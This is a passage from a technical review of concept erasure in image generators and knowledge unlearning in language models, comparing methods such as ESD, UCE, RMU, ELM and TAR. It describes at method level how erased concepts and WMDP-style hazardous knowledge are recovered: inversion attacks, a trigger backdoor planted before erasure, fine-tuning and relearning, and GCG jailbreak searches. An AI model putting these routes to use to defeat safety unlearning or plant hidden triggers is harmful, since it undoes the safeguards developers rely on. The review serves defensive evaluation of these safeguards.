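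The completion test is also less useful to an attacker than to a researcher because it requires the original model, and an attacker who has that model can already use it to generate images of churches.

In the NeurIPS 2025 version of their paper, Lu and colleagues added a test that steers the image as the model generates it. They trained a small classifier to recognise the concept in noisy latents. At every generation step, they shift the latent slightly to raise the classifier's score for the concept. This brought out traces of concepts even in models that had withstood other tests.

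### Filling in a missing piece

Lu and colleagues also gave each model a picture of the erased concept with a square cut out of the middle, and had the model fill in the gap. The classifier recognised the concept in 69.1% of pictures from UCE, 63.8% from STEREO and 61.7% from gradient ascent, compared with 77.7% from the original model.

This looks like the most successful attack of all, possibly in part because the classifier judged the whole picture and the square covered only about a fifth of it. If a photograph shows a steeple above the square and a churchyard on either side, the classifier may recognise a church whatever the model generates in the middle. To measure the model's contribution, the researchers would need to know how often the classifier recognises the concept in the same pictures with the square left plain grey.

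A second score measured how well the contents of the square alone matched the concept's name. The original model scored 29.5, UCE 26.9, task vectors 25.9, gradient ascent 24.8 and STEREO 22.7. These scores are more informative about the models, but they also lack a baseline for a square with nothing relevant in it.

### Running the model backwards

Inversion, the technique behind the *TINA+* attack on VisualErase, relies on a deterministic sampler, which always produces the same picture from the same starting noise and prompt.

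Each backward step should satisfy

z_t = C₁z_{t−1} + C₂ε_θ(z_t, t)

where z_{t−1} is the cleaner latent, z_t the noisier one, and C₁ and C₂ are numbers that depend only on the noise schedule. The difficulty is that z_t appears on both sides, so the program needs the answer before it can calculate it. The usual shortcut is to use the noise prediction for z_{t−1} instead. This causes a small error at every step, and the errors accumulate.

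The attack in *TINA* (2026) corrects them by optimisation, adjusting z_t at each step until the two sides of the equation nearly agree. The same edited model then redraws the picture from the resulting noise. The prompt stays empty in both directions. Most erasure methods change how the model responds to a word, so an empty prompt avoids much of their effect.

Weng and colleagues used the simpler form of inversion to measure how much the prompt matters. With an empty prompt, the erased object returned in 92.9% of images from ESD, 94.4% from Receler and 94.9% from UCE. The rate was lower when the prompt named the object, but still above 50% for every method. The drop is what one would expect if the edit mainly steers the model away from the object's name.

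The same team built a defence, IRECE, which finds the parts of the picture that respond to the concept and replaces them with fresh noise partway through generation. With an empty prompt, it reduced the rates to 35.1% for ESD, 42.2% for Receler and 54.4% for UCE. IRECE is a step in the program that runs the model, so someone running a model with open weights could leave it out.

*Memories of Forgotten Concepts* (Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues, 2025) found many starting latents for each erased picture, with likelihoods similar to those of latents for ordinary pictures. The existence of these latents would matter less if they were so unusual that random sampling would practically never produce anything like them.

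*TINA+*, the successor to *TINA*, is the most successful of these attacks at recovering erased objects. Across eight erasure methods, Xiang and colleagues recovered churches in 89.5% of attempts on average, parachutes in 88.5%, garbage trucks in 79.3% and tench in 75.0%. Against STEREO, the rates ranged from 66% to 80%. They also used ESD to erase parachutes from PixArt, a newer type of model called a diffusion transformer. Plain prompts then produced no parachutes in 50 attempts, while *TINA+* recovered 42.

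### Does the input carry the concept in with it?

An attacker who supplies a picture of a church and gets a church back may have learned nothing about the model's weights. People use textual inversion to add things that a model's developers never included, such as a particular dog, and latent inversion to edit photographs that were not in the model's training data. Both techniques might therefore produce a church from a model that was never trained on churches.

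Xiang and colleagues tested an extreme case by running inversion on a network with random weights, which had learned nothing. Standard inversion still "recovered" the Van Gogh style in 48% of attempts, and the original *TINA* attack did so in 60%. For pictures of one celebrity, the figures were 86% and 88%. These results could only have come from the pictures the researchers had supplied.

The random network gave itself away by the size of its latents. As a picture turns into noise, the sum of the squared numbers in its latent should follow

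expected ‖z_t‖² = ᾱ_t‖z_0‖² + (1 − ᾱ_t)D

where z_0 is the latent of the clean picture, D is how many numbers it contains, and ᾱ_t falls from 1 towards 0 as the noise increases. For these pictures, D is larger than ‖z_0‖², so the sum should rise. In the random network it fell, which suggests that the supposed noise was partly a faint copy of the picture. *TINA+* penalises latents whose sum is far too small, and it begins the inversion from a picture that already contains some real noise. With both changes, the success rate on the random network dropped to zero for the style and for the celebrity.

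The control removes one serious source of false positives, but it is an easy test to pass because a random network can't draw anything. A model trained on millions of pictures without churches would still have learned about stone walls, arched windows and towers. Given the right starting latent, it might assemble them into a church. Results on VisualErase partly address this concern. It draws other things well, and *TINA+* never recovered Van Gogh's style from it, so the attack does not succeed on every working model. But VisualErase's developers trained it to turn Van Gogh pictures into realistic ones, so it differs from a model that never learned the style.

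Some inputs can carry more information about a concept than others. Eight tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 can hold at most about 125 bits. At 16-bit precision, the limit is about 12,000 bits for a word vector of 768 numbers and about 260,000 for a Stable Diffusion latent of 16,384 numbers. An attack may use far less than these limits. If eight tokens recover a detailed church, most of the detail must have come from the model's weights. But recovering a concept with a short prompt does not prove that the model still had that concept, because the prompt may describe an unfamiliar object in terms of familiar ones. A model that had never learned about zebras might draw something close to one when asked for a striped horse.

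The extra noise that Lu and colleagues used contains no information about the concept, so when ESD-x produces an erased object under random noise, the object has to come from the model and its ordinary prompt. That is good evidence of suppression. However, the 30.7% success rate is based on the best of 24 images, and a model that drew the object 1% of the time would draw it at least once in 24 independent attempts about 21% of the time. The test is therefore better evidence that the concept is still there than of how often an ordinary user would see it. Classifier guidance is weaker evidence of suppression, because the classifier learned what the concept looks like from pictures and passes some of that information to the model at every step.

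To settle the question for textual inversion or latent inversion, researchers would need a control model that never learned the concept, such as one trained on the same data without churches. They would test it with the same attack, pictures, budget and classifier as the edited model. Suppose textual inversion produced a church in 71% of images from the edited model and 70% from the control. The attack would then reveal almost nothing about what erasure left behind. If the control produced a church in only 5% of images, most of the difference would have to come from the edited model's weights. Lu and colleagues instead compared their edited models with the original, which measures how much each edit reduced the concept but not how much of the recovery came from the input.

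The objection matters less if the only question is whether people can misuse the model. If an invented word reliably produces new pictures in a living painter's style, the painter will not care whether the style came from the weights or the vector. Latent inversion is less useful here because the attacker already has the picture it reproduces.

### A trigger planted before the erasure

An attacker who can access the model before the developer erases a concept can prepare an input in advance instead of searching for one afterwards. *Erased but Not Forgotten* (ICML 2026) describes such an attack, called an Erasure Evasion Backdoor. The attacker secretly links a harmless-looking trigger, such as an unusual word, to a concept the developer is likely to erase. After the erasure, the concept's usual name may no longer work, but the trigger can still produce the concept. The attack worked against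 current methods for erasing objects, celebrity faces and other concepts.

An attacker needs access to the model or its training to plant the trigger, but can then use it in an ordinary prompt. Rate limits do little to stop this, because the attacker already knows what to type. The objection that the input itself supplies the erased information doesn't apply either, because a single arbitrary word cannot describe a face. The face must still be in the weights, which is direct evidence of suppression, though only for models in which someone has planted a trigger.

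The attack is a particular problem for a developer who downloads a model and erases a concept before releasing it again. Tests that use the concept's name and synonyms are unlikely to include the trigger, and a search guided by the model's weights may stop after finding a different prompt that restores the concept. The trigger may still work after the developer blocks that prompt.

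## Does fine-tuning bring an erased image concept back?

Fine-tuning can restore an erased image concept, sometimes almost completely, even when the new training images are unrelated to it. People routinely fine-tune open image models to add a product, a drawing style or a pet. When this kind of harmless fine-tuning brings back an erased concept, researchers call it concept resurgence. Someone who wants the concept back can also fine-tune the model specifically to restore it.

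### Training on unrelated pictures

Suriyakumar and colleagues, who introduced the term, tested seven erasure methods, including ESD, UCE, MACE and SalUn. The other three were SDD, which trains the model to respond to the concept's name as it would to an empty prompt; Scissorhands, which, like SalUn, retrains the weights that most influence the concept; and EraseDiff, which treats erasure as a two-level optimisation problem.

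They tested each method on four erasure tasks in Stable Diffusion 1.4: 100 celebrities, the character Iron Man, three kinds of object (automobiles, ships and birds), and several kinds of unsafe imagery. They then fine-tuned each model for 1,000 steps on pictures of the same general type that did not include the erased concepts. For celebrities, they used 250 pictures of ten other people, and for objects, 40 pictures of subjects such as trout, bees, roses and lobsters.

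The table gives the percentage of images in which an automatic grader recognised an erased concept, before and after fine-tuning.

| Method | Celebrities, before | Celebrities, after | Objects, before | Objects, after | Iron Man, before | Iron Man, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14.4 | 95.0 | 19.2 | 99.0 | 0 | 10.0 |
| SDD | 55.6 | 96.5 | 0 | 35.5 | 0 | 10.0 |
| EraseDiff | 0 | 69.3 | 0.2 | 99.5 | 0 | 36.7 |
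| Scissorhands | 7.5 | 89.3 | 39.9 | 99.9 | 0 | 13.3 |
| SalUn | 36.3 | 93.9 | 83.1 | 91.3 | 0 | 10.0 |
| MACE | 4.2 | 39.1 | 4.5 | 3.3 | 10.0 | 26.7 |
| UCE | 0.1 | 0.4 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 0 | 0 |

Concept resurgence is better evidence that a concept was suppressed rather than removed than textual inversion or latent inversion, where the attacker's input may supply part of the concept. Fine-tuning on forty pictures of fish, flowers and insects cannot teach a model to draw a ship, nor can pictures of ten celebrities teach it the faces of a hundred others, so whatever came back must already have been in the weights.

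Some of the figures are weaker evidence than others. SalUn still produced the erased objects in 83% of images before any fine-tuning, so fine-tuning had little left to restore. The Iron Man test used five prompts, so a rate of 10% is only a few images. The paper describes modest resurgence for MACE on all four tasks, but MACE's rate on objects fell slightly.

UCE hardly changed after fine-tuning with either training method. The team trained all the weights of the UCE models but generally used LoRA adapters on the others. When they used adapters on UCE too, they found no resurgence. However, UCE mostly failed to erase unsafe imagery, so fine-tuning made little difference there. On prompts chosen because they usually produce such images, a classifier flagged 65% of UCE's images after erasure and 67% after fine-tuning.

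The researchers repeated three of the tasks on Stable Diffusion 2.1 with ESD, SDD and UCE. The recognition rate for celebrities rose from 29% to 93% for ESD and from 0.2% to 0.4% for UCE.

Resurgence can also begin well before 1,000 steps. After MACE had erased ten celebrities, 20 steps of fine-tuning on 250 pictures brought the recognition rate to 12%. With 50 pictures and the full 1,000 steps, the rate reached 16%. For ESD, resurgence became more severe as more concepts were erased, but the other six methods showed no such trend.

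An erased object can also appear when the prompt asks for something else. For example, the model with automobiles erased drew one in response to "airplane". The team ran 2,000 prompts for objects they had not erased and counted the images that showed an erased object only after fine-tuning. The highest average rate was 0.77%, for SDD with five objects erased. MACE's rate was 0.3% with three objects erased and 0.4% with five, and UCE's was 0.37% with three and 0.03% with five. EraseDiff, Scissorhands and SalUn produced no such images, although all three readily produced erased objects when the prompt named them.

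A rate of 0.4% is eight images in 2,000, and some of those may be classifier errors. But a filter that checks prompts would not catch any of them, because the prompts are harmless. A company that fine-tunes an erased model for its own product therefore needs to retest it afterwards, including with prompts unrelated to the erased concept.

George et al. (2025), in *The Illusion of Unlearning*, also found that erased concepts revived after fine-tuning, even on general or unrelated prompts. They trained each model on ten concepts in succession, starting with those closest to the erased one. That makes their test slightly weaker evidence of suppression, because pictures in styles related to Van Gogh's, for example, may teach the model some features of his style.

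### Why unrelated training undoes an edit

To explain resurgence, Suriyakumar and colleagues analysed a much simpler model, in which a single matrix W predicts the noise. They treat the erased concept as a set of directions, C, and assume that erasure has set W to zero along them. Fine-tuning then pushes the weights in directions of its own. If these overlap with C, the part of the weight change that lies in C has a minimum size:

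‖P_C ΔW‖ ≥ k · √(1 − α_t) · √γ / (α_t λ + 1 − α_t)

Here ΔW is the change in the weights, P_C selects the part of that change in the erased directions, k is a constant, and γ is the overlap. α_t falls from 1 towards 0 as noise increases, and λ is the largest variance of the fine-tuning pictures along the erased directions. If γ is above zero, the right-hand side is too, and the researchers conclude that some resurgence is inevitable.

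The denominator measures curvature, or how sharply the training error changes as the weights move. At α_t = 0.9, lowering λ from 1 to 0.01 reduces the denominator from 1 to 0.109, which makes the minimum movement about nine times larger. When the fine-tuning pictures hardly vary along the erased directions, the error is nearly flat there, so even a weak push can move the weights a long way. Training data that seem barely related to the concept can therefore disturb the edit.

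The formula proves less than the conclusion suggests. It defines γ by the fine-tuning direction that overlaps least with C, so if even one direction has no overlap, γ is zero and the formula no longer guarantees any movement. It also gives only the size of the change, and weights can move within the erased directions without the model regaining the ability to draw the concept. Suriyakumar and colleagues note that they have not extended the analysis to nonlinear models, which include every real image generator.

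Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) explain in *Towards Irreversible Machine Unlearning for Diffusion Models* why the weights might move back towards the original model. Gradient ascent has no natural stopping point, and methods such as SalUn set targets that can be impossible to meet consistently. For example, when a Van Gogh painting has only a little noise added, the style is still plainly visible, so a target that treats the picture as something else makes little sense. Training therefore stops before the weights have settled, and the part of training that protects other concepts keeps them close to where they started. Any further ordinary training can then pull them back.

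Yuan and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning erased models on ordinary pictures unrelated to the erased concept. The attacker does not need to know what the developer erased, and only needs pictures similar to those the developer used to preserve the model's other abilities. An image generator can supply them. The attack restored Van Gogh's style to a model from which SalUn had removed it, but it was not designed for edits such as UCE's.

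Fine-tuning can also reverse forgetting in image classifiers. In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) made classifiers forget particular training examples, which reduced accuracy on those examples to about 50%. Fine-tuning on only the remaining examples raised it to nearly 100%. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* attributes much of the apparent forgetting to a mismatch between the features in the last layer and the classifier that uses them. If the features are still there, a little training may be enough to realign the classifier with them.

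### Restoring a concept on purpose

In deliberate restoration, the attacker trains the model on the erased concept. *Erased or Dormant?* (Liu and Zhang, 2025) tests two ways of doing this on models edited with ESD and UCE. The first is DreamBooth, a personalisation technique that fine-tunes a model to link a rare word to a few reference pictures. The second is ESD's training procedure with the sign reversed, so that the concept's name steers the picture towards the concept again.

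Recovery was measured by comparing each model with the original Stable Diffusion 1.4. A classifier recognised the right object in 74.9% of the original model's images of ten everyday objects. The table shows the averages for the edited models.

| Erasure method | After erasure | After reversed ESD | After DreamBooth |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 0.5 | 76.7 | 47.0 |
| UCE | 11.2 | 48.8 | 58.3 |

Reversed ESD undid ESD completely. French horns, for instance, went from appearing in 0% of images to 100%. UCE was harder to reverse this way, and tench returned in only 4.5% of images, compared with 68% for the original model. UCE resisted DreamBooth less well than ESD did. In timed runs, each attack took less than seven minutes on one consumer graphics card.

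High recovery rates can also mean that fine-tuning taught the model something new. After DreamBooth, the UCE model produced recognisable chain saws in 98.5% of images, compared with 77% for the original model. On a score of how well images match a description of Caravaggio's style, the original model got 0.23, while the ESD model got 0.97 after DreamBooth restored the style. The original model cannot have stored an ability it never showed, so at least some of the increase probably came from the reference pictures.

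Liu and Zhang take the quick recovery as evidence that erasure left most of the underlying ability in the weights. Speed alone cannot show this, because DreamBooth can also teach a model new subjects from a few pictures.

Newer image models are vulnerable too. *Concept Score Relearning* (Tae, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026) applied one attack to both Stable Diffusion 1.4 and FLUX.1-dev, a much newer diffusion transformer trained with flow matching. The attack uses the original, unedited model to generate pictures of the concept, then adds noise to them. It trains the erased model to copy the original's predictions for these noisy pictures, usually with the influence of the concept's name amplified. The attacker needs the weights of both the original and erased models, but doesn't need a collection of pictures or any knowledge of the erasure method.

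The team used 50 prompts per painter and counted an attempt as successful if a 129-category classifier ranked the right painter among its top three. Besides ESD, they tested EraseAnything, designed for flow-matching models, and ConceptPrune, which removes the neurons most closely tied to a concept. The table gives the success rates in percent.

| Model and erasure method | Van Gogh, before | Van Gogh, after | Picasso, before | Picasso, after |
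|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX, ESD | 0 | 12 | 12 | 44 |
| FLUX, EraseAnything | 2 | 36 | 12 | 90 |
| FLUX, ConceptPrune | 14 | 18 | 10 | 86 |
| Stable Diffusion, ESD | 4 | 36 | 6 | 84 |
| Stable Diffusion, EraseAnything | 12 | 76 | 16 | 96 |
| Stable Diffusion, ConceptPrune | 12 | 34 | 26 | 76 |

Van Gogh's style came back less often on FLUX than on Stable Diffusion. Erasure may work better on FLUX, or unedited FLUX may be worse at imitating Van Gogh, but the comparison does not include unedited FLUX's success rate. For a group of concrete things, which Tae and colleagues call entities, recognition after ESD rose from 10% to 51% on FLUX and from 1% to 56% on Stable Diffusion. One attack took about five minutes on FLUX and under two and a half on Stable Diffusion, using a single data-centre graphics card.

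These results show how easily someone can get the erased model to draw the concept again. They are weaker evidence of what the erasure left behind, because the attack trains the erased model to copy the original, which can still draw the concept. The same training might teach Picasso's style to a model that had never learned it. The attack also requires the original model, so a developer who never releases that model would not face it.

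### Defences against fine-tuning

Yuan and colleagues built a defence, DiMUM, based on their explanation of why concepts return. It trains the model to produce substitute pictures when given the erased concept's name, using the ordinary training error. Because this error has a minimum, the weights can settle there instead of stopping partway. In their experiments, DiMUM resisted their attack better than earlier methods.

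Another defence, Meta-Unlearning, simulates later fine-tuning during erasure and prepares the model so that an attempt to restore the concept also destroys related, harmless ones. This makes restoration less useful to an attacker. However, *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Aladawi, Alam and Karray, 2026) points out that the defence cannot distinguish an attacker from someone adapting the model for a legitimate purpose. Meta-Unlearning also takes about two hours on expensive hardware.

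Their own defence takes about six minutes and works on a model that has already been through erasure. To protect the erasure of golf balls, the program runs the model on prompts for similar-looking things, such as pearls, eggs and ping-pong balls, and records the main directions of activity in each layer. It then trains the model for another 100 steps, removing from each update the part that lies along those directions:

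g ← g − gP

where g is the update for a layer and P is the matrix that picks out the recorded directions.

Aladawi and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning brings erased concepts back in Stable Diffusion 1.4, using up to 500 pictures and a ten-stage sequence like the one in *The Illusion of Unlearning*. They checked the model at checkpoints 0 to 9. They counted a concept as revived when a classifier recognised it in at least 30% of images and a second score came close to the original model's.

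In models edited with ESD-u, golf balls returned at checkpoint 1 without the defence and at checkpoint 4 with it. When the defence used other sports balls instead of similar-looking objects, golf balls returned at checkpoint 2, so appearance mattered more than category. In models edited with ESD-x, golf balls returned at checkpoint 4 with or without the defence.

The defence appeared to work best on Van Gogh's style. Without it, the style returned to the ESD-u model at checkpoint 6, and recognition peaked at 71.4%. The defence lowered that peak to 28.6%, which the team reports as complete protection. But 28.6% is just below the 30% threshold and well above the level of about 5% measured before fine-tuning, so much of the style's return may have gone uncounted.

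The projection applies only to the developer's 100 steps, so it cannot ensure that later fine-tuning won't undo the erasure, though the paper presents it as a guarantee. Someone who downloads the model can fine-tune it without removing anything from the updates. Golf balls came back at checkpoint 4, so the protection is limited in practice too.

### Why the rankings change

UCE was the most robust of the seven methods under harmless fine-tuning but among the weakest under textual inversion, which recovered the erased concept in 71% of its images. One plausible explanation is that UCE edits only the model's response to the concept's name. Training on pictures of other people is unlikely to reconnect a celebrity's name to their face, but textual inversion can recover the face without using the name.

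Suriyakumar and colleagues similarly suggest that UCE is robust partly because it maps the name directly onto a more general concept, such as "a celebrity", and edits only the cross-attention layers. The location of the edit cannot fully explain this robustness, because ESD also edited the cross-attention layers in their main tests, and the celebrities it erased returned almost completely.

UCE's robustness also depends on whether it erased the concept to begin with. In tests by Aladawi and colleagues, UCE kept Van Gogh's style below the revival threshold throughout, but a classifier still recognised golf balls in 80% of its images before any fine-tuning. Liu and Zhang found the same weakness, with a rate of 68.5%. Aladawi and colleagues suspect UCE is sensitive to its settings and the form of the text embeddings.

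The ranking of other erasure methods also changes with the attack. Textual inversion recovered more than half of the objects Receler had erased, but fine-tuning did not revive Van Gogh or golf balls. Attacks that change the weights also don't always recover more than attacks that change only the input. Tae and colleagues found that UnlearnDiffAtk recovered Van Gogh's style from the ESD version of FLUX in 14% of attempts, while their fine-tuning attack did so in 12%, a difference of one image in 50.

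Which version of ESD is more resistant also depends on the attack. ESD-u was about twice as resistant to textual inversion as ESD-x, but fine-tuning restored both golf balls and Van Gogh's style sooner in ESD-u. Aladawi and colleagues attribute this to the layers each version edits. ESD-u changes weights throughout the image network that ordinary fine-tuning also updates, so fine-tuning can reverse the edit directly. ESD-x changes only the connection to the text, which took more training to restore in their tests.

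## How is knowledge removed from a language model?

An image model has a connection between the prompt and the picture that a developer can edit separately, but a language model does not. The same layers read a question and produce the answer, so unlearning has to change how the network handles a subject wherever it comes up. Most methods do this by fine-tuning the model on two collections of text. The forget set contains examples of what the model should lose, and the retain set contains examples of what it should keep. Lang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Downgrade to Upgrade*, write the general objective as

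ℓ_f(θ; D_f) + λ ℓ_r(θ; D_r)

where D_f is the forget set, D_r the retain set, θ the weights, and ℓ_f and ℓ_r the losses, or errors, that training tries to reduce on each. Raising λ puts more weight on keeping the model's other abilities and less on forgetting.

If the aim is to remove private or copyrighted text, the forget set can be the exact training documents, and the ideal result is a model retrained on everything else. The TOFU benchmark, used in *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024), makes it practical to compare an unlearned model with that ideal by using biographies of 200 invented authors. Researchers can fine-tune one model on all 200 biographies and a control on only 180, then check whether unlearning the other 20 makes the first model behave like the second.

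However, nobody can list every document a model learned virology from, so the forget set for hazardous knowledge is only a sample of the text on the subject. The model must also forget what it learned from the rest. Researchers usually measure this with WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The questions test related expert knowledge, not instructions for weapons. Each has four answers, so random guessing scores about 25%.

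### Gradient ascent and NPO

As in image models, gradient ascent reverses ordinary training and has no natural stopping point. For a question x and answer y in the forget set, it minimises

L_GA = E[log π_θ(y | x)]

where π_θ(y | x) is the probability that the model gives to the answer. Zhang and colleagues show that each step can push just as hard after the model has forgotten an answer as before. In their tests on TOFU, the model's general performance quickly fell to zero and it produced gibberish, a failure they call catastrophic collapse.

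Stopping gradient ascent early solves only part of the problem. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* concludes that gradient ascent moves the weights along a new path rather than reversing the original training, which leaves the model's internal representations largely intact.

Negative Preference Optimization, or NPO, adapts a technique for training chat models on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. NPO drops the preferred answers and treats everything in the forget set as rejected:

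L_NPO = (2/β) E[log(1 + (π_θ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))^β)]

Here π_ref is the original model's probability for the answer, and β controls how quickly the gradient shrinks as the answer becomes less likely. Unlike the loss for gradient ascent, this loss cannot fall below zero. For each example, its gradient is that of gradient ascent multiplied by 2r^β/(1 + r^β), where r is the ratio of the new probability to the original one. With β = 1, this factor starts at 1, drops to 0.18 when the answer is a tenth as likely as before, and drops to 0.02 when it is a hundredth as likely. Each example therefore has less influence on training as the model forgets it.

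Zhang and colleagues prove that NPO moves towards collapse exponentially more slowly than gradient ascent. On TOFU, it was the first method to give reasonable results when forgetting 50% or more of the data, while earlier methods struggled with 10%. But the loss depends only on how likely the model is to give certain answers, so a low loss may mean that the knowledge has been suppressed rather than removed.

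### Disrupting internal representations

Representation Misdirection for Unlearning, or RMU, changes what happens inside the network. As a language model processes text, each layer turns each token into a long list of numbers, called its activations, which the next layer uses. RMU disrupts these numbers on hazardous text so that later layers can't make sense of them. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), which introduced both the questions and the method, gives it a loss with two terms:

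L = E_forget ‖h(t) − c·u‖² + α E_retain ‖h(t) − h₀(t)‖²

Here h(t) is the activation for token t at a chosen layer, h₀(t) is the same activation in a frozen copy of the original model, and u is a random unit vector fixed throughout training. The constant c sets how large the new activations should be, and α sets the weight of the retain term.

Suppose a developer wants a model to forget economics, and the activation for "inflation" is (1, 2). If u is (0.6, 0.8) and c is 10, training pushes the activation towards c times u, which is (6, 8). This vector is over four times as long, and its direction is unrelated to prices. Training also keeps the activation for "football", which is in the retain set, near its original value. An earlier version of the method, called CUT, steered activations in the direction associated with a novice. The researchers found that CUT worked because it made the activations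 larger, and that a random direction worked just as well.

RMU updates the weights in only three layers. On Zephyr-7B, a small open model, it reduced accuracy on the biology questions from 63.7% to 31.2% and on the cybersecurity questions from 44.0% to 28.2%. Accuracy on MMLU, a general test covering 57 subjects, fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%.

The damage to neighbouring subjects was greater. Accuracy on virology and computer security dropped sharply, even though the questions covered introductory material. In another test, RMU reduced accuracy on law from 56.7% to 27.8%, but it also reduced accuracy on jurisprudence, which the researchers wanted to keep, from 71.3% to 37.0%. Economics was easier to separate from econometrics, where accuracy fell by only about four points.

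*Improving the Robustness of Representation Misdirection for Large Language Model Unlearning* (2025) found that models edited with representation misdirection can misbehave when an otherwise harmless question contains a single token from the forget set. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) criticises the method for disturbing all features of the text alike and proposes a more selective version.

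RMU's developers tested it with GCG, a program that searches for a string of tokens to add to a prompt so that the model gives a forbidden answer. GCG succeeded against the original 34-billion-parameter model in fewer than 50 steps, but had still failed against the RMU version after 2,500 steps, which took more than seven hours. The test covered only two prompts. They also trained simple classifiers to read the right answers from the model's activations, and these did only slightly better than chance.

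In an early summary, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that helped create the WMDP benchmark, wrote that unlearning methods "remove hazardous knowledge from the model altogether". *The WMDP Benchmark* more cautiously acknowledges that RMU may obscure knowledge more than remove it, because the method changes so few layers. When the researchers fine-tuned an RMU model on the cybersecurity forget set, its performance on cybersecurity questions recovered. They had developed RMU for companies that keep their weights private, and left relearning in open models to future work.

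Representation rerouting, also known as circuit breaking, trains a model so that its activations on harmful prompts become orthogonal (at right angles) to the original ones, as Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) explain in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. It doesn't push the activations toward any particular target. If the original activation is (3, 4), for example, then (−4, 3) meets the goal because 3 × (−4) + 4 × 3 = 0. The new vector has no component along the old one, so later layers no longer receive the signal they would normally turn into a harmful answer.

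Rerouting barely affected the model's ordinary conversation. On MT-Bench, which scores conversations out of 10, the rerouted model got 8.0 and the original 8.1. But rerouting did not make the model resistant to tampering. After five kinds of fine-tuning attack, jailbreak prompts succeeded 84.8% of the time on average, compared with 72.5% for a model with only ordinary refusal training.

### Making the model answer like a novice

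The RMU model produced gibberish when attacked with GCG. A model that breaks down whenever a subject comes up is less useful, and it shows an attacker what the developer tried to erase. In *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models*, Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues (2024) instead specify what the model should write. Their method, Erasure of Language Memory (ELM), uses the idea behind ESD, which Gandikota also led.

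The program runs the original model on text from the forget set three times: on its own, after a prefix presenting the writer as an expert, and after a prefix presenting the writer as a novice. It then combines the three predictions for the next token:

P_erased(x_t) ∝ P(x_t) × [P(x_t | novice) / P(x_t | expert)]^η

Suppose the subject is Harry Potter, the text so far is "Harry's owl is called", and the only possible next words are "Hedwig" and "Snowy". The original model gives "Hedwig" a probability of 80%, which rises to 90% with the expert prefix and falls to 30% with the novice prefix. With η = 1, the unscaled score is 0.8 × 0.3/0.9 = 0.27 for "Hedwig" and 0.2 × 0.7/0.1 = 1.4 for "Snowy". Scaling the scores to sum to 1 gives "Hedwig" a probability of 16%. The edited model is trained to make these predictions without a prefix, and to match the original model's predictions on the retain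 set. Smaller models may also need training on sample text to stay fluent. The developer trains only low-rank adapters in the early layers.

On Llama 3 8B, ELM reduced accuracy on the biology questions from 71.2% to 33.3% and on MMLU from 62.1% to 57.2%. RMU did worse on both, leaving accuracy at 49.4% on biology and 40.1% on MMLU. On Zephyr-7B, the model RMU's developers had tuned it on, the two methods erased knowledge about equally well, but the model edited with ELM wrote more fluently about the erased subjects. RMU's weak result on Llama may therefore be partly due to poorly chosen settings.

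### Training against a simulated attacker

The training objective of Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), unlike these, includes a simulated attack on the model's weights. TAR resembles AdvUnlearn, the image method that repeatedly searches for a prompt and then erases what the prompt recovers, except that AdvUnlearn's attack changes the model's input.

Tamirisa and colleagues start with a model that has already been through a simpler unlearning method. In the inner loop, the program copies the model and fine-tunes the copy for 64 steps on the forbidden subject, as an attacker would. In the outer loop, it measures how well the attack worked and changes the original weights so that the same attack would work less well next time. The full objective is

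minimise over θ: λ_TR E_attack[L_TR(attack(θ))] + λ_r L_retain(θ)

where attack(θ) stands for the weights after the simulated attack, L_TR is low when the attack has failed, and L_retain protects the model's other abilities. For hazardous knowledge, the team ran the outer loop 750 times.

Calculating exactly how each original weight affects the result of a 64-step attack would take too much computation, so TAR approximates it by treating the attack as a fixed shift. Suppose an attack moves a weight from 0.50 to 0.62, and the gradient computed there gives a reduction of 0.01. TAR applies that reduction to the original weight, lowering it to 0.49.

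The choice of L_TR was crucial. Training the model to make the attacker's error as large as possible only delayed the attacker briefly. The error rose sharply during the first few steps of the attack and then came back down. A better loss made the attacked model's predictions as uncertain as possible, spreading the probability over many tokens. With this loss, the model eventually resisted all 64 steps.

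The table gives accuracy, in percent, for Llama 3 8B protected by RMU or TAR. The figures after attack are averages over 28 fine-tuning attacks. Retained accuracy is the score on unrelated MMLU subjects before any attack.

| Subject | RMU, before | RMU, after | TAR, before | TAR, after | RMU, retained | TAR, retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 31.2 | 57.7 | 24.0 | 31.3 | 65.8 | 54.9 |
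| Chemistry | 27.5 | 44.6 | 29.2 | 27.6 | 67.6 | 57.9 |
| Cybersecurity | 29.5 | 39.9 | 26.3 | 29.5 | 66.8 | 55.8 |

With TAR, the model's score stayed close to the 25% expected from guessing, but TAR also lowered its score on the retained subjects by 10 to 12 points. Without any protection, the model scored 68.2% on those subjects for both chemistry and cybersecurity. When the team used TAR to protect refusals instead of removing knowledge, jailbreaks still succeeded 63.9% of the time after tampering.

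Most of the 28 attacks ran for 1,000 steps and some for 5,000, far more than the 64 steps used in training. In one attack, the attacker's error plateaued after 200 steps and stayed level until step 1,000. Tamirisa and colleagues make a narrower claim in the abstract published at the ICLR conference in 2025, that attackers cannot remove the safeguards "even after hundreds of steps of fine-tuning". Other teams later recovered far more knowledge than these averages suggest. Tamirisa and colleagues had themselves found that two attacks using parameter-efficient fine-tuning, the family of methods that includes LoRA, defeated TAR. They expected that further work could easily fix this weakness.

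### Choosing a flat place to stop

Sharpness-aware minimisation, or SAM, prepares for tampering with less computation. Picture the forget loss as a landscape in which each position is a setting of the weights and lower ground means better forgetting. Ordinary unlearning may stop at the bottom of a narrow valley, where a small step in any direction leads uphill and brings the knowledge back. SAM looks for a broad valley floor. Lang and colleagues describe sharpness-aware unlearning as a contest between the developer and the worst small change to the weights:

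minimise over θ: max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ of ℓ_f(θ + δ; D_f) + λ ℓ_r(θ; D_r)

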